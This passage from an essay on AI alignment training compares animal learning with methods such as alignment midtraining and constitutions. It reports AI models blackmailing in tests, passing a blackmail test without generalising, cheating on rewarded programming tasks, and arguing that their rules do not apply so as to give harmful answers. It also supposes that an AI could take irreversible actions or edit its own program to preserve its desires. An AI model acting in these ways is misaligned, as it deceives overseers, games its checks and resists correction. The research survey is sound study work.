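The lessons also conflict on whether training should include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples of good conduct in situations like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model on three constitutions with the same rules and found little difference between giving no reason, saying that the constitution assigns the rules, and justifying them by a deeper value. That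 value was loyalty to American interests, so the study may not be a good test of whether moral reasons help.

The format of the training data may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests that question-and-answer pairs quickly teach patterns tied to one context, while a model has to extract more general concepts to learn from documents.

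Trial and error needs a trustworthy test, which is harder to find for values than for abilities. No rule determines whether an answer was kind in the way that the rules of chess determine who won. Many AI systems already generate their own curricula, but these mostly train abilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so its opponent grew stronger as it improved. Robots can choose their own targets for reaching, and game-playing programs have explored difficult games using a built-in reward for novelty. Language models can write programming problems for themselves and run code to check the answers.

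A bad test can make a poor training method look good. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than later models did. Designers who kept the generator with the best score might therefore get one that teaches a model how to pass the test.

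### What later rewards do to early lessons

Animals provide some evidence that early learning persists. A finch's song becomes fixed, and a chick that has switched its preference to a second object can later return to the first. But an animal's later rewards come largely from the same inborn circuits as its early ones, whereas AI developers can reward a model for anything, including behaviour that its earlier training discouraged.

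Early lessons seem to last when later training agrees with them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on constitutional documents and then rewarded them for harmless behaviour. The documents' benefit remained, and the models' behaviour continued to improve. Tice and colleagues also gave their models ordinary training as assistants. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for a model trained without those documents.

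Training that ignores values can weaken the effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents. The researchers trained models on them after pretraining and before reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The documents still made a difference on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but on average had no effect in tests where models could act.

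In most of the conversation tests, stories about good AIs and stories about bad ones helped about equally. In the terms used for retinal waves, the documents seem to have played a permissive role in these tests, since they helped regardless of their message. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct more easily. The experiment used only one kind of document and no safety training, so other approaches might work better.

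A small amount of conflicting data can reverse a model's behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for trading voyages. They first used documents generated from a short specification to teach a model to follow a fictional charter, even when a ship that broke the charter's rules was cheaper. They then trained the model on 8,192 examples. When the cheapest ship satisfied the charter in every example, the model later followed the charter in 90% of cases where it conflicted with profit. When 164 of the examples (2%) put profit ahead of the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

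A simple calculation helps explain this result. Suppose a learner starts with odds of a million to one that it should follow the charter, and each conflicting example is ten times as likely if profit is the real aim. Six such examples make the odds even, because 10⁶ is a million. The other 8,028 examples fit both aims equally well, so they don't change the odds. The model generalised from the only way it had been shown to resolve a conflict.

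What the model said about the charter hardly changed. It still knew the rules and said it preferred following them to making a profit, but it became more likely to break them as obeying them became more expensive. A model that values rules should follow them even at some cost, so this model's ability to recite the charter was no evidence that it valued the charter.

Khursheed and colleagues trained more directly against a model's early lessons. They taught it a constitution through documents, examples and reward, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 rounds, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution. After 120 rounds, the two models differed little. The constitution-trained model had retained its rules but learned to interpret them narrowly. In 92% of its harmful answers, its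 written reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the other model.

Some effects of the training survived outside the rewarded behaviour. Even after being rewarded for cheating on programming tasks, constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated written tasks. Minder and colleagues also found that further training on chemistry material weakened every model's values, but models trained with reflections from the start kept their lead. Mixing in one earlier safety example for every 20 new chemistry examples restored most of what every model had lost. Repeating some earlier examples during later training may therefore be more practical than trying to make the effects of the initial training permanent.

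Early training seems to influence what a model does in situations that later rewards don't cover, but it cannot be relied on when those rewards conflict with it. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Designers would still have to get the rewards right. Rewarding good character directly may also work. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements that extended to other subjects and lasted under adversarial pressure.

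### Inborn drives for brain-like AI

Byrnes would specify an AI's values mostly through rewards. He expects the most capable AI systems eventually to resemble the brain, with a general learning system steered by built-in drives. One way to make them safe would be to work out how human social instincts operate and build in an edited version, perhaps with more compassion and less pleasure in others' misfortune. Good values would then come from suitable drives and experience together.

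On this view, a good upbringing is not enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes without giving them human values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued that children respond to kind parents because evolution equipped them to, and that a machine will not unless someone designs it to. If these arguments are right, Turing's child machine would need more built-in mechanism than he supposed.

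Byrnes also expects much of the effect of early experience to fade in a system that never stops learning, because the system will settle on whatever suits its drives and its environment. But early experience could still matter. People from different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and before an AI outgrew its early desires, it might take irreversible actions or edit its own program to preserve those desires.

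The neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have neglected the signals that determine what a network learns. An animal that learned only from survival and reproduction would learn too late, so evolution added intermediate rewards for things such as play and exploration. Marblestone suggests comparing the relevant circuits in related species with different social instincts to find which simple signals produce something like friendliness.

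Drives of this kind also generate data. A rat that enjoys play seeks out partners, whose responses teach it restraint. Designing such a drive would therefore mean designing part of a curriculum as well as a reward. Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive may be essential early in training, when a system does not yet know what is worth finding out, but dispensable later.

Marblestone warns that this is not a quick route to safe AI. Mapping the circuits would take very large projects, and what works in a human brain might not work in a far more intelligent machine. If language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design, Byrnes's theory may do little to help make them safe.

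### Compounding errors, crude targets and missing surroundings

A generator with a small flaw could produce a large one if each model helps to train the next. Let d be how far one generation's values are from what the designers intended. Suppose that the next generation inherits a fraction c of that error and adds a new error b:

d(next generation) = c × d(this generation) + b.

If c is 0.86, the figure that Fehér and colleagues estimated for finches, the error never exceeds b/(1 − 0.86), or about seven times b. If c is 1, the error grows by b every generation and reaches 20 times b after 20 generations. If c is 1.1, so that each model amplifies what it inherits, the error after 20 generations is about 57 times b.

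In finches that learned from isolates, c stayed below 1 because an inborn bias pulled their songs back towards normal. Showing each new model the original constitution, as Kutasov and colleagues do when Claude rewrites its answers, might have a similar effect, but it would not correct a misreading of the constitution that every model shares. Aydin and colleagues propose that a teacher model pass on its values along with its knowledge, which could also make the teacher's mistakes harder to remove.

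The target may also be too crude. A chick can become attached to a box, and an AI could become attached to whatever its judge approves of. Drechsler and Plump would make the target explicit by writing values as rules that a program can check. In their system, protecting life has a priority of 100 and telling the truth a priority of 50, so the program will lie to an attacker rather than reveal where a victim is. People can inspect these priorities, but the system still needs a way to determine whether an action endangers a life or manipulates a person. If that determination is wrong, the program will make a bad choice even though it applies the rules correctly.

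Finally, an animal's way of generating its own training data works partly because its surroundings are dependable. A chick's vague preference is enough because the first large moving thing it meets is nearly always its mother. A baby can learn from replies because the people around it already speak and usually reply. An AI that generated its own training data would need equally dependable surroundings, and its designers would have to supply them.

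Human company would be especially difficult to provide. Byrnes suggests that a brain-like AI might run a thousand times faster than a person and get the equivalent of 20 years of experience in a week. A thousand hours of conversation with a human would add six weeks to that one week of training, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip it. Byrnes wonders whether such a system could learn mostly from videos of people, which can be sped up. But the people in a video would not respond to the system, so it would miss the kind of experience that babies get by babbling.
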